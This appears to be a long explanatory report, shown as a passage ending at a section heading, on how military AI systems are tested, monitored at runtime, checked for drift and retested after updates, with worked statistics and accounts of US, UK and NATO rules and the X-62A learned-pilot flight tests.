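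The standard does not prohibit such a network. If a programme leaves index 1 work incomplete, it must document the software's contribution to the risk as high. The manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. But paying for more work will not make a large network's parameters readable, so in practice the manager must often choose between seeking acceptance of the risk and redesigning the system.

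Redesign may not change the index much. Adding an independent laser sensor that can abort the landing might make the function semi-autonomous, but its index would remain 1 because the worst accident is still catastrophic. Even if the function were classed as redundant, the index would be 2, and engineers would still have to analyse the network's design. The sensor could make the drone much safer, but the required evidence would still be difficult to produce.

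### British and NATO rules

Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), also separates data for development from data for independent checks, but uses different names. Developers use "test data" to decide when a model has trained enough, which is partly what Americans use validation data for. A separate team checks the model with "verification data". The policy recommends collecting verification data separately from the training data where possible, but does not explicitly require the team to hide it from developers.

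In other respects, JSP 936 is more specific than the US manual. Verification must cover the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases. Developers must also show that the system behaves safely on inputs from outside the domain. If the evidence is too uncertain for a particular use, the ministry must not adopt AI for it.

JSP 936 sets no general pass marks or sample sizes. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, developers may be able to argue that it creates no greater risk than what it replaces. This standard is useful for planning a vehicle's route, where people's past performance provides a comparison, but it can be difficult to apply if nobody has recorded how often people fail.

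The ministry calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished when it published the policy. The UK Defence Journal reports that every major part of the ministry has now appointed a senior officer responsible for AI. The Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

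The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (RN 2025/04, October 2025) gives additional guidance on AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It recommends that early projects use supervised learning, freeze the model and limit it to a defined operational design domain. Engineers can also add safety monitors, built by conventional methods, to limit what the model can do.

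Performance targets must suit the conditions of use, and developers must demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk. The authority considers it infeasible to test AI in all foreseeable conditions and calls such testing "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". The notice is guidance and refers applicants to EASA's concept paper and the work on ED-324, so British military aviation relies on the same unfinished standards as civil aviation. The drone's landing function would fall within the notice's scope, but a detector that only draws boxes for an operator probably would not.

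NATO has less detailed rules. Its 2021 principles for responsible use commit members to test AI for defined uses throughout its life, but leave the test methods to other procedures. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence reported that a NATO review board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) drew 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO. To apply these general practices to a particular system, testers still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

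### Fewer people to review the plans

In the United States, DOT&E makes part of that decision. It approves test plans for programmes on its oversight list, including 87 in fiscal year 2025, and in its annual report it supports design of experiments and rigorous statistics. Because the manual sets no minimum sample sizes, the loss of DOT&E's experts matters more.

GAO's figures for the office's sections add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare section went from 19 positions to four, then rose to five. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* puts the starting total higher, at 126 positions, 106 of them filled. Both sources report that 30 remained after the cuts.

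The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes were cancelled and some entries were merged. The number of programmes per position in GAO's figures still rose, from about three before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026.

Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

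Some feared that the armed services could avoid tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for buying weapons. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee such programmes.

It is too early to measure the effect of the cuts on the tests themselves. DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. But fiscal 2025 ended only four months after the cuts, and many of the tests must have been planned before them.

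Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a different account of the lost positions. According to Breaking Defense, he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and he estimated the changes would save $300 million a year.

### The 2026 strategy and its waiver board

In January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy for making the US military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy also calls for the latest commercial AI models to reach military users within 30 days of public release.

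Title 10 requires a major weapon programme to complete an initial operational test before full production, and the board cannot waive that requirement. The board does appear to have the power to waive the manual's requirement for an independent test set, because that is department policy. A cheap reconnaissance drone may never become a major programme, in which case its testing requirements would have much less legal protection.

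The department argues that delay also harms soldiers, who must fight with older tools while the enemy improves. Its strategy states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants operators to try systems in the field and provide feedback within days. Hegseth has called obstacles in testing and other areas "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

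This case supports testing earlier and more often, but it doesn't justify skipping an independent test. In December 2025, GAO found that most of the department's weapon-testing policies did not fully reflect the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and keep asking users for feedback. Field trials can also reveal problems that don't appear in a developer's images.

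An example shows how much a short test can help. Suppose the current detector finds 70% of vehicles. A new one should find 85%, but there is a 10% chance that a serious fault limits it to 30%. Fielding the new detector without testing gives an expected detection rate of 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 30% = 79.5%, better than keeping the old one. Now suppose testers first run 20 independent encounters and accept the new detector only if it finds at least 12 vehicles. A faulty detector would pass about one time in 200, and a good one would fail less than one time in 700. If the old detector stays in use whenever the new one fails the test, the expected rate rises to about 83.5%.

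Such a test might take a few days. It would not detect a failure that occurs once in 1,000 encounters, so the argument for speed is strongest when users can tolerate such failures and return to the old system. That argument is much weaker for a weapon that could kill civilians before anyone notices a fault.

DOT&E's records also give reason to expect faults. From 2016 to 2024, the office found 89 of 167 systems, or 53%, fully effective in operational use. In 2025 it found four of 11 fully effective, but 11 systems are too few to show that weapons have become worse. These figures cover many kinds of system and may not represent AI projects.

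Kane and Chaudhry (2026) criticise the strategy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They call the removal of old barriers overdue, but argue that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They warn that compressing evaluation into 30 days could slow adoption, because operators will bypass systems they have no reason to trust. The West Point experiment modestly supports this, since cadets changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser was well tested.

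Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating priority projects and had not publicly reported their status by mid-August. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not assign the work to an office or direct money to it.

A legal critique, *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), objects to the board's waivers on different grounds. It argues that they make oversight a negotiable exception rather than a baseline. How serious this is depends on what the board waives. Testers lose nothing when it waives a duplicate form, but waiving the independent test set removes their best protection against a model tuned to its own test. Where secrecy permits, publishing each waiver with the evidence that replaces the missing test would let outsiders judge how much protection was lost.

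The department's programme for responsible AI faces similar limits. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, reported that the Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees the programme, had problems with staffing and collaboration. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February. GAO recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define roles in the forum where officials resolve problems with responsible AI.

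Officials say that Pentagon projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO examined included weapons that recognise targets and see through camouflage.

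## How is a system checked after approval and retested after a change?

Approval covers one version of a system and the conditions its testers expected. In service, the reconnaissance drone may meet conditions that nobody tested, and its developer will probably want to retrain it. Engineers therefore add safeguards that work during each flight, look for changes across many flights, and retest every new version.

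### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance limits the harm that an unproven component can do, instead of proving beforehand that the component works. It grew out of research in the 1990s on "simplex" control systems, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a more capable but less trusted one. The main aviation document is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. Its design has five parts:

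- The complex function is the component that engineers have not assured by the usual aviation methods, such as a neural network.
- The input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies.
- The safety monitor continuously compares the system's behaviour with set limits.
- The recovery function is a trusted backup that can keep the system safe.
- The switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the backup, as the monitor directs.

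Suppose a neural network steers the drone, which must stay at least 20 metres above the ground. The drone can descend at 5 metres per second, the system needs one second to detect a problem and switch to the backup, and the backup needs another 5 metres to stop the descent. The monitor must therefore act at a height of 30 metres or more. ASTM requires designers to account for all such delays and advises them to prevent rapid switching back and forth. The US Air Force has a similar system on its F-16s, where the pilot is the "complex function" and the system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

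This design moves the safety claim from the network to the parts around it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a steering error could be catastrophic, those parts need level A. Engineers can meet that level by conventional means, because "hand over below 30 metres" is a requirement they can trace to code and test.

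The claim holds only when the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can deal with it. For example, a backup that climbs away from an unsafe landing does not work when the battery is nearly empty. ASTM requires designers to determine when both are effective and to use the system only under those conditions.

The backup can also be a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs in which a network proposes escape paths and a monitor checks each one. If the network fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last one that passed the check.

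*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a related method on the X-62, a modified F-16. The program blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly. In September 2024 it completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. Even if these had been random trials, they would show only that the failure probability was below about 19%.

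### The monitor's own misses and false alarms

An altimeter can measure the drone's height independently of the network, but no simple instrument can check whether a detector has missed a car, so designers have to use imperfect monitors, such as the laser sensor that can abort the drone's landing. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) points out that a monitor is a safety-critical component and needs the same evaluation as any other.

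Suppose the landing function picks an occupied spot in one emergency out of 100, and the laser monitor stops 99% of those landings. The combined failure rate is then one in 10,000. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testing the parts separately seems to take far fewer trials, with 299 failure-free trials of the landing function and 299 dangerous landings that the monitor stops.

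Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this shortcut "illusory", because the share of hazards a monitor catches depends on which hazards the learned part creates. For example, a laser sensor might detect 99% of cars but only 20% of thin cables. Retraining the landing function could then have this effect:

| Per 100,000 landings | Old version | New version |
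|---|---|---|
| Landings aimed at cars | 90 | 8 |
| Landings aimed at cables | 10 | 12 |
| Share of these that the monitor stops | 91% | 52% |
| Collisions | 8.9 | 9.7 |

The new version makes 80% fewer dangerous choices, but the drone has more collisions. An analyst who assumed that the monitor still stopped 91% of dangerous landings would predict only 1.8 collisions.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car driven by a neural network. They saved the network at several stages of training, recorded its crashes, and replayed them with a laser-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before impact. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and could make the car as a whole less safe even when the network's driving had improved.

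The monitor's tests must therefore use hazards that the current landing function produces. If the function produces one hazard in every 100 landings, collecting 299 hazards takes about 29,900 landings, so testing the parts separately saves almost no landings. Simulation can supply these landings if it reproduces the right mixture of hazards.

False alarms can also use up every landing attempt. If the monitor wrongly aborts 5% of safe landings and the battery allows only two attempts, this happens in about one emergency in 400, assuming the false alarms are independent. ASTM recommends that designers write an acceptable false-alarm rate into the specification.

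### Monitoring the operating domain

Another kind of monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one on a small drone in October 2022. The drone stood in for an air taxi, and its detector looked for people, represented by mannequins, around a landing site. The detector's domain covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical.

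The drone made 12 flights and took 6,993 pictures. The researchers labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects:

| | All sampled pictures | Pictures inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Detection probability | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The domain limits clearly separated easier pictures from harder ones. But the size of the gain depends on the flight plan, because six of the 12 flights were planned to break at least one limit. A drone that rarely leaves its domain would benefit much less. Even inside the domain, the detector missed 13% of the objects, and this monitor cannot catch those misses. The monitor informed a human operator and was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test an automatic handover.

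In April 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compared three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways. The detector made at least one error in 20.2% of them. The study used measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), which count the errors a monitor removes, the errors that remain and the correct outputs it rejects. Converted into rejection rates, the results were:

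| Monitor | What it checks | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Aircraft position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | General appearance of the image | 20% | 19% |
| Model behaviour | Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three | | 48% | 39% |

In the study, the three monitors together caught about half the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct outputs, so the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20% to 18%. The operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors did little better on these images than rejecting a fifth of them at random.

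Those two monitors detect unusual conditions rather than errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 99.8% of images with slight random noise, although the detector was right on 68% of them. With a moderate frosted blur, the monitor caught only 16% of the detector's errors. The paper argues that researchers should judge monitors by the wrong outputs they reject, because good results at spotting unusual data can give a false impression of safety.

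### Detecting shift in service

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. Torens and colleagues calculate four properties of each picture: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the brightness is) and the amount of edge detail. They fit a curve to each property's distribution in the training data and set a cut-off beyond which there are too few examples to trust the detector.

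Several cut-offs together can produce many false alarms. If the cut-offs for the four properties each independently reject 1% of ordinary pictures, the monitor rejects 3.9% of them. At ten pictures a second, that is about 1,400 false alarms an hour. A stricter cut-off may improve the detector's accuracy on the remaining pictures, but it leaves the drone without its detector more often.

Checking properties one at a time also misses unusual combinations of values. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how properties normally vary together. Suppose entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.9. A picture two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2.1. A picture two standard deviations above average in entropy and two below in edges has a distance of about 8.9, although neither value alone is extreme.

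On their last flight, Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The edge measure never exceeded 0.01 in the blurred pictures and never fell below 0.1 in the comparison flights, so a simple limit would separate the two sets. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed. So a monitor can detect this fault, but one flight with one kind of blur gives little information about other flights or other kinds of blur.

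Some monitors use a second neural network to recognise unusual inputs. Christensen and colleagues left these out of their comparison because a learned monitor would also need training and assurance, and might need its own operational design domain.

A shift may also be too small to show in single pictures, so analysts compare batches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two batches on one measurement, such as brightness. For every brightness level, it calculates the share of pictures in each batch that fall below that level, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. With 500 independent pictures in each batch, a gap above 8.6 percentage points would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Analysts must again allow for the correlation between pictures from one flight. With very large batches, the test will also detect differences too small to affect the detector.

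Repeating such a test every day creates false alarms. At a 5% level, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79% even if nothing changes. Sequential charts are designed for repeated checks. One of the most common is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the share of unusual pictures on flight t exceeds its normal average. The constant k, often 0.5, pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing has changed. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 per flight until it passes an alarm level h. For independent flights with roughly normal variation, the average results are:

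| Alarm level h | Flights between false alarms | Flights to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | Flights to detect a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 340 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | About 930 | 10 | 38 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 delays detection of the larger shift by two flights but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. A simpler rule that gives an alarm only when a single flight is three standard deviations above average would take about 44 flights to detect the same shift. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly once a day and have their own charts, with h at 5, will have a false alarm about every nine days.

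Programmes could use such figures to define "timely" in the US requirement for timely drift detection. In aviation, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

### When labels arrive late or never

An alarm from any of these methods shows that the inputs have changed, not that the detector has become worse. Testers need the right answers to measure errors. Patrols that investigate boxes can supply enough of them to estimate precision, but do not reveal the trucks that the model missed.

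People can look for misses in a random sample of pictures where the detector drew no box, but this takes a lot of work. If one picture in 100 contains a vehicle and the detector misses 10% of vehicles, only about one unboxed picture in 1,000 contains a miss. People would have to label 10,000 pictures to find about ten misses. Flying over friendly trucks whose positions are already known takes less work, but those trucks may not be hidden the way enemy trucks are.

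Labels can also arrive too late to help with the current version. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of a blood test for cancer that its developers check against diagnoses made over the following 30 months. If the drone's labels take three months to arrive and the developer retrains monthly, the developer may discover a sudden rise in errors only after three newer versions have entered service. Each record must therefore include the version that produced it.

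Acting on an output can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines this problem in medicine. If a doctor treats a patient after a warning and the patient stays well, a correct warning may look like a false alarm. When the drone aborts a landing, nobody sees whether it would have hit something. Storing the pictures lets people judge the decision afterwards.

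*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends keeping inputs that a monitor flags, both for retraining and for future test sets. These inputs are useful examples of difficult cases, but their error rate is not an estimate of the system's error rate in service.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Developers may retrain a model when conditions in the field change or when they find a weakness. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, calls for revalidation at regular intervals or after particular events, and for careful control over which version is in use.

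The most efficient comparison runs both versions on the same cases. Suppose testers use 1,000 independent vehicles:

| | New model finds it | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds it | 810 | 40 |
| Old model misses it | 60 | 90 |

The detection rate rises from 85% to 87%. The 900 vehicles on which the models agree do not show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test measures how far the disagreements depart from an even split:

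χ² = (60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4.0

The p-value is about 0.05 (0.057 by an exact calculation), which is borderline evidence of an improvement. If testers ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate tests, the p-value would be about 0.20. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from almost zero to four percentage points.

The 40 new failures need review even if the average has improved. They may be acceptable if they are scattered among distant, blurry vehicles. But if 30 of them are fuel trucks that the old model found reliably, the new model has a specific fault, and a commander who needs to find fuel trucks should keep the old model.

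Sometimes developers only need to show that an update does no harm, for example when they compress a model to save power. Testers should then set the largest loss they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and show that any loss is smaller. A non-significant McNemar result does not show this, because the test may have had too little statistical power to detect a loss. If two equally good models disagree on 10% of vehicles, testers need about 6,200 vehicles for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of one percentage point at a one-sided 5% level, and about 1,550 to rule out a loss of two points.

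The monitors need retesting too. An out-of-distribution monitor built from the old training data may still reject snow after the new model has learned to handle it. Vardal (2024) describes a cycle in which a monitor's alarm leads to an assessment of the impact, then retraining, new monitors and an updated safety case.

### How a test set wears out

A developer who reuses a test set to compare many versions may choose one that did well by chance, even if each comparison includes a significance test. Suppose a developer tries ten versions that are no better than the current model, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If their chance errors are independent, the probability that at least one looks significantly better is about 22%.

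Safety requires engineers to review failures, but doing so more directly makes the test set less useful for the next comparison. If they examine the 40 new misses and collect similar pictures for training, the next version will probably do well on those 40 vehicles whether or not it has improved elsewhere.

One remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the permitted error among them. For 12 releases a year and a total error of 5%, each test gets about 0.4%. Each release then needs about 5,480 trials without a failure, instead of 2,995, to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. This correction is enough if the developer does not use earlier results to design later versions.

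If the developer does use them, the tester can limit the damage by revealing less. Twelve pass-or-fail answers can lead a developer to at most 4,095 different models. A Hoeffding bound that holds for all of them at once needs a sample nearly four times as large as a bound for one model does. If the tester instead reports exact scores on 1,000 cases, there are so many possible models that the sample must be about 26 times as large as for one model. Feng and colleagues also mention methods from machine-learning competitions that protect the test data with privacy-related techniques, such as adding random noise to the reported scores.

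The best remedy is fresh data. After each release, testers can give the developer the failures they reviewed and replace the test set with vehicles from recent flights. This costs more but keeps the test closer to current conditions.

### Approving a change process in advance

If every update needs a new approval, users may wait months for a correction that took a week to make. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed an alternative for medical software. A manufacturer would state in advance what it might change and how it would test each change. Once the agency had approved that plan, the manufacturer would not need a new approval to release a change that passed the tests.

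The case for this approach is strong when conditions change quickly. A frozen detector may get worse as an enemy adopts new nets, so delaying an update can also do harm. Reviewers can examine the test procedure carefully once and calculate how often it would accept a bad update. ASTM's standard has a similar aim. One benefit ASTM lists is that the complex function can be upgraded after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

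Performance can decline gradually when each update is compared only with the model it replaces. Suppose each monthly update may be up to one percentage point worse than the previous model. If every update is 0.8 points worse, a detector that starts at 90% will be at about 80% after a year, although every update met the rule. Drug regulators use the term "bio-creep" for the same problem, which can arise when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last.

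Comparing every update with the original model prevents a long decline below the starting point, but it can allow later gains to be lost. If updates have raised the detection rate from 90% to 95%, a new update that lowers it back to 90% would still pass.

Feng and colleagues simulated several rules for approving updates. An update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than slightly worse on any other. Simple rules that ran each test at a fixed error level regularly led to gradual decline in performance. Rules that controlled the total number or proportion of bad approvals greatly reduced this decline and still accepted most useful updates. Their method includes alpha-investing, in which each test uses up some of the permitted error and each successful test restores part of it. They also tested each model only on data collected after its developer had proposed it.

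These results assume that the population does not change and that correct labels are available, neither of which is safe to assume in war. The rules also cover only the measures in the plan, so an update could pass even if the updated system missed every fuel truck. Feng and colleagues add that manufacturers may have commercial reasons to make changes that don't help users.

The findings of Terrosi and colleagues are another objection to ASTM's claim about upgrades, though how serious it is depends on the monitor. The 30-metre height limit remains valid for any new steering network if the backup can recover from the drone's fastest possible descent. The laser monitor has no such guarantee, so testers must measure the combined system again whenever the landing function changes.

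Advance approval therefore suits the detector that draws boxes for an operator if testers have fresh labelled data, people review new failures, and the unit can return to the old version. For the landing function, an approved plan should still require thousands of new trials for each release. Agents that change while in use fit such a plan less well because there may be no fixed version to test.

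## Do the methods work for reinforcement learning, language models and agents?

The US test manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, and the first edition of ED-324 also excludes reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense plans to update its manual when test procedures for these techniques mature. EASA's Issue 3 covers reinforcement learning, but in September EASA (2026) still described the document as a proposal.

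Under the US exclusion, the manual's rules on datasets and model access do not apply to a major weapon programme with a reinforcement-learning component, but the programme must still complete the operational test that Title 10 requires.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn high rewards. Nobody labels the right action for each situation, so testers cannot score a policy as they would score a vehicle detector. Each action also affects which situations come next. If an aircraft always turned left under an old policy, its flight records contain few of the situations it will meet after turning right under a new one.

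Testers can instead score whole engagements. If the policy is frozen, each engagement is one trial that ends in a win or a loss, and the usual confidence intervals and zero-failure calculations apply. The mission profile must include opponents as well as weather and starting positions, because a policy that wins 90% of its engagements against familiar opponents may lose to a pilot who flies differently.

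### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The US Air Force has used machine-learned policies to fly the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 on which engineers also tested a backup controller. The work began with simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The policy described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) came second in the trials and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Even if the five fights were independent, they show with 95% confidence only that the policy would beat that pilot more than about 55% of the time.

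According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the learned pilots practised in "billions" of simulations and consistently beat human pilots there. But these simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. A policy learns only from the rewards and limits that engineers include, so some of the wins may have depended on turns that would damage a real aircraft. Engineers added structural limits before the live flights.

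The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flight tests in December 2022, all against simulated opponents. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A first fought a crewed F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights, so the total is unclear.

The learned pilot flew with several safeguards. The Air Current describes a system from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, also reports a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and minimum separation of 1,000 feet. In nose-to-nose passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot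 School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes over the 21 flights, or about 4,800 per flight. Engineers could switch between learned pilots in minutes and fly an updated one within hours. In one case, human pilots found that the software was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, so engineers added a limit on closing speed to the training. Shield AI reports that later flights were safer and more precise.

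These flights are good evidence that engineers can test unproven policies safely when independent limits and safety pilots protect the aircraft, but much weaker evidence about any one policy. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. If all 21 flights had used one version and none had needed a takeover, they would show with 95% confidence only that pilots would have to take over in fewer than about 13% of flights. With many versions, there is even less data on each.

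The flights also do not show how well the learned pilots fight. DARPA's programme manager declined to give the results of the dogfights, citing classification. To consider a pilot ready to fly, Shield AI required a kill rate above 90% in offensive fights and a loss rate below 10% in defensive ones.

Real combat would also be harder. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the software received its opponent's position and movement directly, as fewer than 100 numbers. It did not have to find the opponent with a radar or cope with jamming. Air Force Materiel Command calls the X-62 a "developmental testing sandbox", a description that fits these flights.

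### Flight tests in 2025 and 2026

Later tests have removed some of these simplifications. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, Air Force students and Lockheed Martin trained AI pilots to dodge missiles. They randomly varied the simulated conditions, hoping the range would cover those of real flight. Aerospace America reports that they developed dozens of AI pilots and flew at least five of them in about six flights against simulated missiles. One AI pilot surprised the crew by banking right and pushing the nose down to turn left.

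Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. Participants told *Aerospace America* that the aim was to test this transfer, and that some missiles were impossible to evade. The five AI pilots averaged only about 20 test points each. If one evaded 16 of 20 missiles, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate in those conditions would run from 56% to 94%.

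The next project, HAVE HEAT, used a real infrared sensor and a crewed T-38 jet as the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI locked onto the target, a task people had done in the earlier dogfights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. If no attempts failed and all 27 were independent, the failure rate would be below about 11% with 95% confidence. If intercepts on the same flight always succeed or fail together, there are only eight independent trials, and the limit rises to 31%.

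In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI had flown an ordinary fleet F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a human pilot aboard. The agency plans to use such aircraft to test several AI pilots together. Those tests would fill a gap in the research on reinforcement learning for long-range air combat, which consists mostly of one-against-one fights, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026).

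The Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, have also passed several milestones:

- Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A completed its first fully autonomous flight, as Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, reported in October.
- An F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit, according to Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*.
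- A YFQ-42A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

A first success shows that something is possible, but by itself it rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the usual confidence level. Conventional software can also fly an aircraft autonomously, so these milestones are not necessarily evidence about learned systems.

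### Language models in military use

A language model generates text piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps towards a goal.

Armed forces already use language models in war. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In May, the department allowed eight companies, up from one, to supply advanced models to its most secret networks. In June, it launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders.

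### Separating variation between runs from variation between scenarios

Suppose a headquarters uses an agent to read the drones' reports of trucks, check them against maps and unit positions, and propose where to send patrols. Testers write 100 scenarios and run each once. The agent produces an acceptable plan in 80.

Two very different agents could get this score. One always succeeds in 80 of the 100 scenarios and always fails in the other 20, so users could avoid the kinds of situation it cannot handle. The other succeeds 80% of the time in every scenario, so it could fail in any of them, but running it again may replace a bad plan with a good one.

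Testers can distinguish these cases by running each scenario twice, with the same model, tools and starting memory. If the agent succeeds with probability p in a scenario, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is twice the variance of a single run. For an overall success rate s, testers can therefore estimate:

variance between runs = share of scenarios where the two runs disagree ÷ 2

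variance between scenarios = s(1 − s) − variance between runs

Suppose both runs succeed in 72 scenarios, both fail in 12, and one succeeds and one fails in the other 16. The success rate is still 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance between runs of the same scenario is half the share of scenarios with mixed results, or 0.16 ÷ 2 = 0.08. The variance between scenarios is the remaining 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, so half the total variance comes from the agent's inconsistency.

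These figures also help testers plan a larger test. With m scenarios and r runs of each:

variance of the score = (variance between scenarios ÷ m) + (variance between runs ÷ mr)

| 1,000 runs divided into | 95% margin of error | Can testers separate the two kinds of variation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios, one run each | 2.5 points | No |
| 500 scenarios, two runs each | 3.0 points | Yes |
| 100 scenarios, ten runs each | 5.8 points | Yes |

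Repeated runs of one scenario, like video frames from one flight, add less information about the average than new scenarios do. Two runs per scenario is a good compromise here, but more are worthwhile where a single failure would be disastrous.

Inconsistency between runs can also make an improvement look real when it is not. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) cites an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs.

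### How errors compound

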